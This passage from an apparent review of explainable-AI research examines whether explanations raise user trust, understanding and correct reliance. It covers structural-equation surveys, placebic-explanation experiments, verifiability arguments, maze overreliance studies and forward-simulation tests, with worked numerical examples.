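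Shin, Zaid and colleagues (2022), in *In Platforms We Trust?*, apply the idea of separate cognitive routes to the higher-stakes decision of whether to disclose personal information to a news platform. They test how interpretability affects privacy and argue that an account of how users process information could help improve both privacy and trust. Understanding what the platform does with their history lets readers decide sensibly whether to share more of it, but the mere presence of an explanation may reassure them into sharing it with a platform that is no safer than before.

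Other surveys report similar links between trust and use. Shin and Chan-Olmsted (2023; Jieun Shin, not the Shin whose model is described above) found that people who trusted an explainable fake-news detector were more likely to intend to adopt it. That is unsurprising, but it is harder to determine whether the explanation produced the trust.

### What a structural model can show about causes

Researchers usually test a chain like Shin's with structural equation modelling. Respondents rate several statements for each concept, such as "I can see why the app chose this article" for explainability and "I would rely on this app" for trust. The researcher combines the answers into one score per concept, draws arrows between the concepts and estimates a coefficient for each arrow. A standardised coefficient of 0.6 from explainability to trust means that, other things in the model being equal, people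 who score one standard deviation higher on explainability score 0.6 standard deviations higher on trust. The model fits if the arrows together reproduce the correlations in the survey.

A good fit is weaker evidence for a causal model than it sounds. Suppose a hypothetical survey finds correlations of 0.60 between explainability and trust, 0.70 between trust and acceptance, and 0.42 between explainability and acceptance. These results perfectly fit a model in which explainability raises trust and trust raises acceptance, with no other link, because 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. Two rival accounts fit them equally well.

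| Account | Explainability and trust | Trust and acceptance | Explainability and acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability raises trust, which raises acceptance | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| People who already want to use the app come to trust it, and then rate it as more explainable | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Trust from years of good experience raises both other ratings | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

A survey could have ruled out all three accounts. For example, a correlation of 0.65 in the last column would have meant that some link was missing. But more data of the same kind can't help researchers choose between accounts that predict the same numbers, so they take the direction of the arrows from their theory.

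Shin's own papers seem to differ on whether explanation comes before trust. In the 2021 model, trust follows from explainability. *Why Does Explainability Matter in News Analytic Systems?* reports analyses in which explanatory cues mediate between trust and expected performance, which, read literally, puts trust before the cues. Perhaps trust and explanation influence each other, but correlations between ratings can't show this.

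Randomly assigning who sees an explanation would help only partly, because an experimenter can't randomly assign how explainable a person finds the system or how much that person trusts it. Nearly every arrow in Shin's model runs from one perception to another, so the coefficients on those arrows would still be correlations even in a randomised experiment.

### Experiments that assign explanations at random

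The two kinds of evidence can look different even within one study. In *Explanation matters*, Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023) had participants compare signatures and pick out the forgeries with help from an AI. A randomly chosen group also saw SHAP feature attribution scores. To the researchers' surprise, the scores had only a small, though statistically significant, effect on how explainable people thought the AI was. But perceived explainability was strongly related to trust and perceived usefulness.

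Only the small effect comes from random assignment. The strong relation is between two sets of ratings by the same people, and could have arisen because those who liked the tool rated it highly on everything. Consistent with this, Hamm and colleagues found in an unplanned analysis that hedonic factors (roughly, how enjoyable the tool was) were also related to perceived explainability.

Even if the strong relation is entirely causal, the explanation would have only a modest effect on trust, because the effects along a chain multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that seeing the scores raises perceived explainability by 0.2 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of perceived explainability raises trust by 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing the scores would then raise trust by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 800 people in each group to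 have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Experiments in this field are seldom close to that large, so it is not surprising that their results on trust vary.

They do vary, as Hamm and colleagues' summary of earlier work makes clear. Meske and Bunde tested a hate speech detector with 550 participants and found that explanations raised ratings of trustworthiness, usefulness and ease of use. David and colleagues had 449 people play a lemonade-selling game with real money, and the effects of explanations on trust and readiness to adopt the AI's advice changed between phases of the game. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, 90 people decided whether to raise or lower a dose of insulin. Explanations made the system more persuasive but did not significantly improve performance on the task. The second camp would predict that last result, although with 90 people spread over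 several conditions, a small improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

Trust can also stay where it is while behaviour changes. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), 380 online workers made pricing decisions with an AI's recommendation. Some saw feature importance explanations, some saw counterfactuals and some saw no explanation. The researchers measured trust with an established questionnaire and reliance with "weight of advice", which is

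(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

If someone first sets a price of £100, sees a recommendation of £120 and settles on £110, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. It is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it completely.

Neither kind of explanation changed trust. Both could increase reliance, but only for some decisions, and it mattered more whether the decision was about raising or lowering a price. This is hard to reconcile with models in which explanations work by increasing trust, since people moved towards the advice without reporting more trust. The paper suggests that ordinary biases in human judgement, unrelated to transparency, may have had a stronger effect than the explanations. The null result on trust should be read cautiously, because with about 127 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference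 of about a third of a standard deviation but would probably have missed one of 0.14, as in the last example. Weight of advice is also limited as a measure, because it shows how far people moved towards the advice but not whether they were wise to do so.

The same paper cites other cases where users' attitudes did not match their behavior or performance. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Szymanski and colleagues found that users preferred visual explanations to written ones but performed significantly worse with the visual ones.

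Pictures also failed to help in a study of film recommendations. *Is explanation the cure?* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, compared explanations of a single recommendation, explanations of how the system works in general, and "joint" explanations that did both. One joint explanation described comparing a film's features with the user's profile and gave the film a "75% fit". As plain text, the joint explanations modestly but significantly increased trust and improved attitudes to the system. Those gains disappeared when Wang added illustrations, which Wang attributes to the extra mental effort of taking in pictures that did not fit well with the text. This result counts against the idea that people trust a system more when its explanations look more polished.

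Wang also tracked participants' eyes. People looked longer at joint explanations, and those who looked longer tended to understand the system better but did not trust it more. Wang infers that people form trust more quickly and intuitively than understanding. An exploratory analysis of a later experiment with news recommendations suggested instead that trust can develop more slowly, through understanding. Explanations improved people's scores on a test of understanding, higher scores went with a stronger feeling of understanding, and that feeling went with more trust. The two accounts are in tension, and the second assumes causal links between test scores, the feeling of understanding and trust, none of which was randomly assigned. If the second account held up, it would help the first camp's case, because trust that follows from real understanding is much less likely to be misplaced.

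In that news experiment, participants who knew more about AI, were more skilled in using it and viewed it more favourably gained more understanding from the explanations, and in some cases became more trusting. Those with less knowledge and skill and less favourable views changed little. The first group also thought better of the system even when they saw no explanation. An average effect on trust can therefore hide a rise among people who already had favourable views and almost no change among the rest.

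Atf and Lewis suggest that explanations sometimes fail to raise trust because people may already hold opposing beliefs, find the explanation too technical, or suspect that it is meant to manipulate them. Persuasion may stop working if users recognise it. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, they found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This seems a fair summary of the direction of the evidence. It is less useful for estimating how much trust a designer would gain by adding an explanation, because a correlation between how explainable a system seems and how much people trust it has the same ambiguity as the strong relation in the signature study.

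### Shortcuts that could produce trust

If explanations raise trust without people examining them, people must be relying on some mental shortcut. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues review research suggesting that people mostly process AI explanations quickly and automatically, and that they associate explanations with competence. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar has described a related shortcut, the "machine heuristic", which is the assumption that machines are more objective, accurate and secure than people. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one. They were more likely to give their credit card details to the machine, and the difference was larger among those who believed more strongly in the heuristic.

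That experiment included no explanations, so it bears on them only indirectly. A panel of scores might trigger the machine heuristic by reminding the loan officer that a computer did the calculation. It could also do the opposite, since an officer who assumed the classifier was impartial would have reason to give up that assumption after reading that it had marked an applicant down for his postcode. The heuristic should therefore raise trust only if the explanation's content doesn't undermine the impression of impartiality.

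In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people with and without a background in AI three videos of a robot crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded explorers. All three robots made the same moves. The first gave a reason for each move in ordinary language, the second only announced the move, and the third displayed the numbers the program had used to choose it. Participants compared the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance, and explained their preferences in writing. Because the robots behaved identically, any difference in their ratings had to come from the explanations or their presentation.

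The numbers were Q-values, a program's estimates of how much reward each available move will eventually bring. The program takes the move with the highest value. Suppose the screen shows 4.2 for "up" and 1.7 for "left". A viewer can tell that the robot will go up, and how much higher the value of that move is, but not that there is lava on the left. The numbers were faithful, since they determined the move, but they explained almost nothing about why one move was better than another.

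Both groups nonetheless showed what Ehsan and colleagues call "unwarranted faith in numbers", though for different reasons, and the people with a background in AI were more inclined to trust numbers too much. Their training may have taught them to associate numbers with rigour. If so, developers who test an explanation before release would be poor judges of whether it misleads. Participants were not randomly assigned to the groups, so some other difference between people who study AI and people who don't could explain the gap. Such a difference would less easily explain the faith in numbers that both groups shared.

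The two groups also found uses for the explanations that the designers had not intended, and had different ideas of what made an explanation humanlike. Ehsan and colleagues worry that someone could exploit such reactions to manipulate users' trust. A seller who knew that buyers were impressed by decimals could win their trust with genuine figures that nobody can interpret.

The clearest way to test whether people are using a shortcut is to give them an explanation with no content. Such tests are modelled on a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the reason was a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue.

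Malin Eiband and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in 2019 with a prototype that recommended food. Thirty people received either no explanation, a real one or a "placebic" one, which had the form of an explanation but gave no information about how the system had reached its recommendation. Trust ratings were similar for the placebic and real explanations. The second camp most needs this result, because if an explanation without information can produce trust, that trust can't depend on what people learn from it. But groups of about ten people are far too small to establish that the two kinds of explanation have equal effects, and the experiment could have missed a considerable advantage for the real ones.

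In a less often quoted part of the photocopier experiment, the request was for twenty pages. Only 24% agreed when given an empty reason, the same share as with no reason, while 42% agreed when given a real one. If the same is true of AI explanations, contentless ones should persuade people mainly when little depends on the outcome, as with a dinner suggestion or a cartoon robot. A loan officer who has to defend a refusal to an angry applicant might read the same explanation more carefully, although a bank is a very different setting from a photocopier queue.

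## The view that explanations help when they make answers easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, meaning work out whether it is correct. On this view, explanations so often fail to improve decisions because they don't make this possible. A loan officer, for example, can read an explanation carefully and still find nothing in it that shows whether the decision is right. An explanation that sounds natural or wins people's trust won't improve their decisions either, unless it also helps them check the answer.

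### A route through a maze and a list of scores

Their main example is an AI that has to say whether any route leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. It answers "yes" and highlights one. The user can trace the highlighted route, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right, however the AI found it. Without the highlighting, she would have to solve the maze herself or trust the answer.

Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, which are slow to solve but quick to check. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The time needed to find a colouring may grow exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. The check can also be conclusive in only one direction. If a highlighted route goes through a wall, that route is wrong, but another might exist.

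The signed scores in the loan example don't offer a similar check. The officer can confirm that the applicant missed two payments, but she wants to know whether he will repay, and the scores can't show that. Scores that match her expectations may only reassure her, and she may explain away any that don't. Even when she spots a bad reason, the output could still be right, so she has to assess the application from scratch and saves no time. Fok and Weld also point out that one borrower may repay while another with an identical application defaults. No explanation could have distinguished them when the decision was made.

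The same form of explanation can let users check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted source giving Ulm as his birthplace is enough to confirm the answer. If an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the user still has to check whether the rest of the review is negative.

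Faithfulness matters little on this view, at least for a single decision. A reader could check the steps of the earlier interest calculation even if the language model had reached its answer another way and written the steps afterwards. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations help with other jobs, such as debugging or auditing a model. For example, a regulator who wanted to know whether the bank refused people because of their postcodes would need a faithful explanation, even if it didn't help anyone check a particular refusal.

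Similarly, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found in 1986 that a human group solving mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it to the others. The others had to know enough to recognise a correct solution, which fits Chen and colleagues' argument that explanations work by drawing on what people already know. Fok and Weld class loan assessment as a matter of judgement, where it may not be possible to demonstrate the right answer.

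### What earlier experiments suggest

Fok and Weld sort 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and it requires people to know when to overrule the AI. Fok and Weld also show that even a poor AI can help if its answers are easy to check. Suppose an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but a user can always tell when it is right. A user who gets 80% right alone would accept the AI's correct answers and identify the rest herself, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

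| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all five |
| No | 21 | In none |
| No | 3 | Yes, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Two of the experiments gave people written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld count the reasons as verifiable in the experiment that succeeded, where people could interact with the AI, and as unverifiable in the one that failed. Somebody who hadn't seen the results might have classified them differently.

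Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, and explanations can be useful without reaching it. In Lai and colleagues' film-review experiment, filtered highlights helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, although highlighted words rarely prove that a label is right. That result fits better with Fok and Weld's more moderate claim that verifiability is a matter of degree. They suggest, for example, that highlighting 90% of a route could still save the user enough work to help.

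### When checking is worth the effort

People may not bother to check an answer even if an explanation makes checking possible. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, often without realising it, which would make overreliance partly a strategic choice. This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations, because using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, guessing the calories in each ingredient of a meal and adding them up is no easier than guessing the total.

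A simple inequality captures the main idea. A person checks an answer when

q × L > c,

where q is the chance of error as she sees it, L is the loss she avoids by catching an error, and c is the cost of checking, including her time and effort. Suppose she thinks that one answer in five is wrong and that each error would cost her $1.

| Situation | Expected gain from checking, q × L | Cost, c | Does she check? |
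|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.20 × $1 = $0.20 | $0.30 | No |
| An explanation makes checking easier | 0.20 × $1 = $0.20 | $0.10 | Yes |
| The same explanation also sounds very convincing | 0.04 × $1 = $0.04 | $0.10 | No |

If the AI really is wrong one time in five, the persuaded user in the last row loses an average of 20 cents per answer by not checking, though checking would take only 10 cents' worth of effort. The explanation cut the cost of checking to a third, but it also made errors seem a fifth as likely. A designer who measured only how quickly people could check an answer would miss the second effect.

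The inequality applies when a check catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, the condition becomes q × d × L > c. For a list of factor scores, d may be close to zero, so checking isn't worthwhile no matter how quickly people can read it. Fok and Weld mostly discuss d, while Vasconcelos and colleagues concentrate on c.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online workers in the US, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. When its suggestion was wrong, its explanation showed a route that passed through a wall.

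In the first study, 340 people saw either the suggested exit alone or the exit with the route highlighted. Half of each group did easy mazes (a 10 × 10 grid) and medium ones (25 × 25), and the other half did hard ones (50 × 50). The second study added 170 people who saw the route as a written list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". In the fourth, 114 people each did hard mazes at two bonus rates, $0.01 and $0.50 per correct answer.

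| More overreliance with | Less overreliance with | Mazes | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion only | Highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Suggestion only | Highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written route | Highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written route | Highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
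| $0.01 bonus | $0.50 bonus | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These estimates come from a statistical model and appear to be differences in log-odds; they are not percentage points. If they are log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route as with it. The fourth study found the same benefit from highlighting in a new sample. In an exploratory analysis of the first study, highlighting also raised accuracy in hard mazes.

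The intervals for easy and medium mazes include both zero and sizeable effects, and the interval for medium mazes overlaps heavily with the one for hard mazes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that highlighting helped in hard mazes than that its benefit grows with difficulty. The comparison with written routes is limited because participants were not randomly assigned to an explanation type. The researchers reused the first study's participants and recruited the people who saw written routes later.

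The written routes did not measurably increase overreliance compared with the suggestion alone. Some research on attitudes suggests that any explanation makes people trust the AI more, in which case these should have done so too. But Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept trust out of the experiment as far as they could, by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", giving it no human traits and not saying how accurate it was. The maze results are therefore much more informative about the effort of checking than about persuasive explanations that lower q.

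The bonus results fit the inequality only roughly. The workers' basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. With the larger bonus, someone who expected one suggestion in five to be wrong would gain 10 cents on average by checking a suggestion, as much as they earned in 30 seconds of work. The gain with the smaller bonus would equal barely half a second's pay. Yet highlighting reduced overreliance in the first study, which paid no bonus, so people must have had other reasons to get the answer right. A few participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

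In the third study, 15 people saw the route turn blue wherever it continued beyond a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, though, and software that can mark an illegal step could have withheld the answer instead. In the fifth study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for doing it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. This suggests that people notice how much work an explanation saves them, although 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

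Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had begun two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the AI highlighted the answer in the text. The effects did not look large, and the researchers stopped both studies early, with far fewer participants than planned. They think the passages were too easy to skim for highlighting to save much effort. This is plausible because many participants reported skimming, and it fits the theory. But looking up facts is much closer to what people do with AI than solving mazes is, and explaining the disappointing result afterwards supports the theory less than predicting it would have.

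### Evidence for and against each option

Another way to encourage checking is to give people evidence instead of a recommendation, which Miller (2023) calls "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He describes two imaginary friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller thinks most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, but only three people in an audience of more than 100 told him they preferred Bluster.

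The criticism also applies to the contrastive explanations that Miller's earlier work helped to popularise, because they give reasons only for the AI's choice. They don't help a doctor who disagrees with that choice find out whether any evidence supports her own diagnosis.

Miller illustrates the alternative with a program for diagnosing skin lesions, which fall into seven categories. It works as follows.

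1. The program sets aside unlikely diagnoses and highlights three: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. It does not say which is most likely.
2. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The program lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour and position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour).
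4. She can look at the other diagnoses in the same way, then makes the decision herself.

Miller bases the design on research into how people with expertise make decisions. Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts use intuition to pick a few promising options, then look for evidence about each. Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists found that those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

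Showing both sides gives the doctor more to check, but she may not be able to check it all. She can see whether the lesion is asymmetric, but she has to rely on her own training to judge whether asymmetry should count against basal cell carcinoma. The shortlist is also a kind of recommendation, which is dangerous if the program has wrongly left out melanoma. A hurried doctor could still choose whichever diagnosis has the longest list in its favour.

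Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. He also expects participants in experiments to prefer tools that require less work, even if those tools lead to worse decisions. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes the extra effort the approach requires. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working version for images of skin cancer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which evidence of this kind improved accuracy but slightly increased underreliance.

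### Answers that users cannot check

The most serious problem for this view is that people often turn to AI for answers they can't practically check. A bank has to decide whether to lend before it can see whether the applicant repays, and a patient can't go through years of medical training to assess a diagnosis. Fok and Weld themselves say that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. When an answer is very easy to check, a computer may be able to do the checking instead, for example by testing whether a route crosses a wall. The view may therefore correctly explain why existing explanations fail but offer little help with the decisions that matter most.

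For such decisions, evidence about the system as a whole may be more useful than an explanation of each output. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations for individual patients and asked for proof that the tool had been clinically validated. A hospital can test a tool once on thousands of past cases, but a doctor cannot use a good average record to identify which individual outputs are wrong.

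Defenders of the view can reply that people may still be able to check part of an answer when they can't check all of it. The loan officer can't verify a forecast, but she can confirm that the missed payments belong to the right customer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can't test the pharmacology, but can open the cited leaflet and see whether it gives the warning the chatbot attributes to it. Microsoft's design guide *Verification-focused explanations* recommends this kind of evidence for factual questions and complex visual tasks. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with real users. Experiments have begun to test cited sources in chatbot answers this way.

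A check that catches only some errors can be worth making, but it may leave users more confident than they should be. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and opening the sources would expose 60% of those errors without raising any false alarms. If catching an error saves $1, checking an answer saves an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × $1 = $0.12, so a check that costs 10 cents is just worthwhile. Of every 100 answers, 12 would fail the check and 88 would pass, but 8 of those 88, or about one in eleven, would still be wrong.

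## Do people understand an AI better after seeing its explanations?

Researchers have mostly tested understanding by forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output. People who think explanations should follow human reasoning expect a good one to help the loan officer predict the classifier's decision on the next application, while those who think explanations mainly change attitudes expect her to feel that she understands the classifier but predict it no better than before. Fok and Weld's view implies almost nothing about whether explanations improve understanding, since a person can check a route through a maze without knowing how the AI found it.

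### Keeping the answers out of the explanation

People can do well on this test without understanding the model if they are tested on the same cases that were explained to them. An officer who sees an applicant's signed scores can predict the output for that applicant by adding them up. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticised three earlier studies for explaining and testing the same cases. They also pointed out that LIME, the method behind the highlighted words in Lai and colleagues' film reviews, gives the model's predicted probability along with the scores, so people could read the answer from the screen.

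Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different cases from the ones they explained. They compared each person's predictions after seeing examples with explanations to that person's predictions after seeing the same examples without them. They required an answer for every case, so nobody could skip the cases where an explanation was no help. They also chose test cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Otherwise, someone who knows about films but nothing about the model could do very well. If a model labels 85% of film reviews correctly, a person who always gives the true label will predict the model's answer 85% of the time, but only 50% of the time on a balanced set.

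The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a model would label sentences from film reviews, and others predicted whether a model would put a person's income above $50,000. Each participant studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The experiment also included counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of it. For example, a loan officer might read why a model rejected an applicant with two missed payments, then predict the model's output for the same applicant with only one.

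The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw each kind of explanation. The first two columns of results group the responses by subject, and the last two group largely the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews (62.7% before) | Income records (70.7% before) | Forward simulation (69.7% before) | Counterfactual simulation (63.1% before) |
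|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME scores | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| A rule that almost guarantees the output | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| The most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Edits that would flip the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

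Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant: LIME with income records, and similar cases in counterfactual simulation. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce one such result on average even if no explanation had any effect. But the margins of error are so wide that real benefits could easily have gone unnoticed. The result for LIME in forward simulation is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. Because everyone saw explanations in the second round, some of the gains might come from seeing the examples again, although that can't have helped much if several methods produced no gain.

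Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation. The combined explanation was among the best rated, but it did not clearly improve accuracy on either subject. A designer who relied on the ratings could have chosen this explanation, the longest one, for no measurable benefit.

### A model that was easy to predict but no easier to correct

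Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in all, for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They varied how much people could see of a simple model, rather than explaining a complicated one. The model predicted New York apartment prices by linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Participants saw a version with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with the weights either visible or hidden. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

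In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers in the US were each assigned to one of these four conditions or to a fifth with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed its prediction for each of twelve new apartments, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

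Suppose the visible weights are $300,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, minus a fixed $200,000. A one-bedroom apartment of 750 square feet with one bathroom then comes to $850,000. Anyone who can see the weights can work this out, and participants predicted the visible two-feature model's prices better than those of the other models. If the same apartment has three bathrooms, the formula gives $1.45 million. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's price for odd apartments like this one than people who couldn't, even though understanding the formula should help a person see why the price is too high. On ordinary apartments, they followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than other people followed the hidden eight-feature one, although the model's estimates were better than their own.

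The most likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they met the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, telling participants that an apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also reanalyzed the first two experiments and found that people who saw eight weights predicted the model's estimates less accurately than people in any other condition, including those with hidden weights. This analysis was unplanned, but its result fits the other evidence of overload.

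People who saw two weights did come to understand the model, since the formula they saw was the model itself. Chen and colleagues' theory allows for this result because it separates knowing what a model will output from knowing when it is wrong. These participants are unlikely to have lacked the relevant knowledge, since most adults can see that a one-bedroom apartment doesn't need three bathrooms. They seem not to have used it because they were looking at something else.

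### What people do with the scores

None of these results shows how people used an explanation when it failed to help. To find out, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a classifier's outputs, and then tested 335 people online. The classifiers covered wine, personal income and forest types, and each had five factors and two possible outputs. The researchers labelled the wine outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" because "low quality" would have had its own connotations.

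The figures in this table are invented. A positive signed score pushes towards Type 2 and a negative one towards Type 1. The unsigned scores follow the study's method, which kept only the factors that supported the classifier's output.

| Factor | Value | Signed score | Unsigned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 12.5% (high) | +40 | 40 |
| Vinegar taint | 0.35 g/L (low) | +15 | 15 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 40 mg/L | +5 | 5 |
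| pH | 3.4 | −5 | none |
| Sulphates | 0.5 g/L (low) | −25 | none |

A person might judge every wine by the same few factors, such as alcohol and vinegar. She remembers that earlier wines with plenty of alcohol and little vinegar were mostly Type 2, so she answers "Type 2" for a new wine like that. She can do this without an explanation. Students who had no explanation commonly used this strategy, and some who had one went back to it when the scores confused them.

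Another person uses the scores to pick which factors to compare. For this wine, the factors with the highest scores are also alcohol and vinegar, so he tries to remember earlier wines with similar values for those two. For the next wine, they might be sulphates and pH, and he would compare those instead.

Adding is easiest with signed scores. The scores towards Type 2 total 60 and those towards Type 1 total 30, so the answer is Type 2. People often looked only at the longest bars unless the result was close, in which case they considered the short ones too. With unsigned scores, they had to remember which type each factor usually pointed to before they could add the scores.

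A few people answered by matching patterns of scores. Someone might notice that alcohol has a higher score than vinegar, remember the same pattern from an earlier Type 2 wine, and answer "Type 2" without looking at the values. This goes wrong because a feature's score depends on its value. A wine with 9% alcohol could have an equally high unsigned score for alcohol because its low alcohol content pushed the classifier towards Type 1.

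All four strategies give the same answer for this wine, so the answer doesn't reveal which one a person used. Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote a small program for each strategy and looked for the one that best reproduced a person's 18 answers in each part of the test. Most of the programs treat prediction as a matter of remembering examples:

probability of Type 2 = total similarity to remembered Type 2 wines ÷ total similarity to all remembered wines.

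If a person remembers two Type 2 wines with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 and one Type 1 wine with a similarity of 0.3, the probability of Type 2 is 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75%. Older memories count for less, and in these programs a wine seen four times as long ago has half the weight. The programs differ in whether they compare wines on fixed factors, on the highest-scoring factors or on the scores themselves. The adding program instead totals the factors' votes, weighted by their scores.

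With signed scores on screen, adding the scores was the only strategy that fitted any sessions, apart from random answering. Behaviour varied much more with unsigned scores. Depending on the subject, adding fitted 37–39% of sessions, choosing the highest-scoring factors fitted 18–37%, and matching patterns of scores fitted 3–7%. Another 22–35% fitted attending to fixed factors, which means ignoring the explanation. Adding was the most accurate strategy with unsigned scores too, so many people did not use helpful information they had been shown. When the researchers removed signed scores from the screen, 32–65% of sessions still fitted adding, from memory, and the rest fitted attending to fixed factors.

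These percentages are reconstructed from only 18 two-choice answers per participant, which is limited evidence. Each participant's answers could be matched only to a strategy from the interviews or to random answering, which was the best fit for 14.2% of participants. The programs reproduced people's answers more closely than generic machine learning models did. But on a measure that penalises extra adjustable settings, a generic neural network did better for people who saw signed scores (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). The interviews are firmer evidence for the adding strategy, because every student who saw signed scores described some form of it.

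### What people still know when the scores are gone

Each online participant trained on ten examples with feedback, took two tests of 18 cases each, and then repeated the whole process. One test came with explanations and the other didn't, in random order, except for participants who never received explanations. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's output.

| Condition | Income | Wine | Forest type |
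|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores on screen | 85.8% | 83.8% | 94.7% |
| Unsigned scores on screen | 80.1% | 65.4% | 61.7% |
| Trained with signed scores, then tested without | 79.7% | 66.7% | 56.6% |
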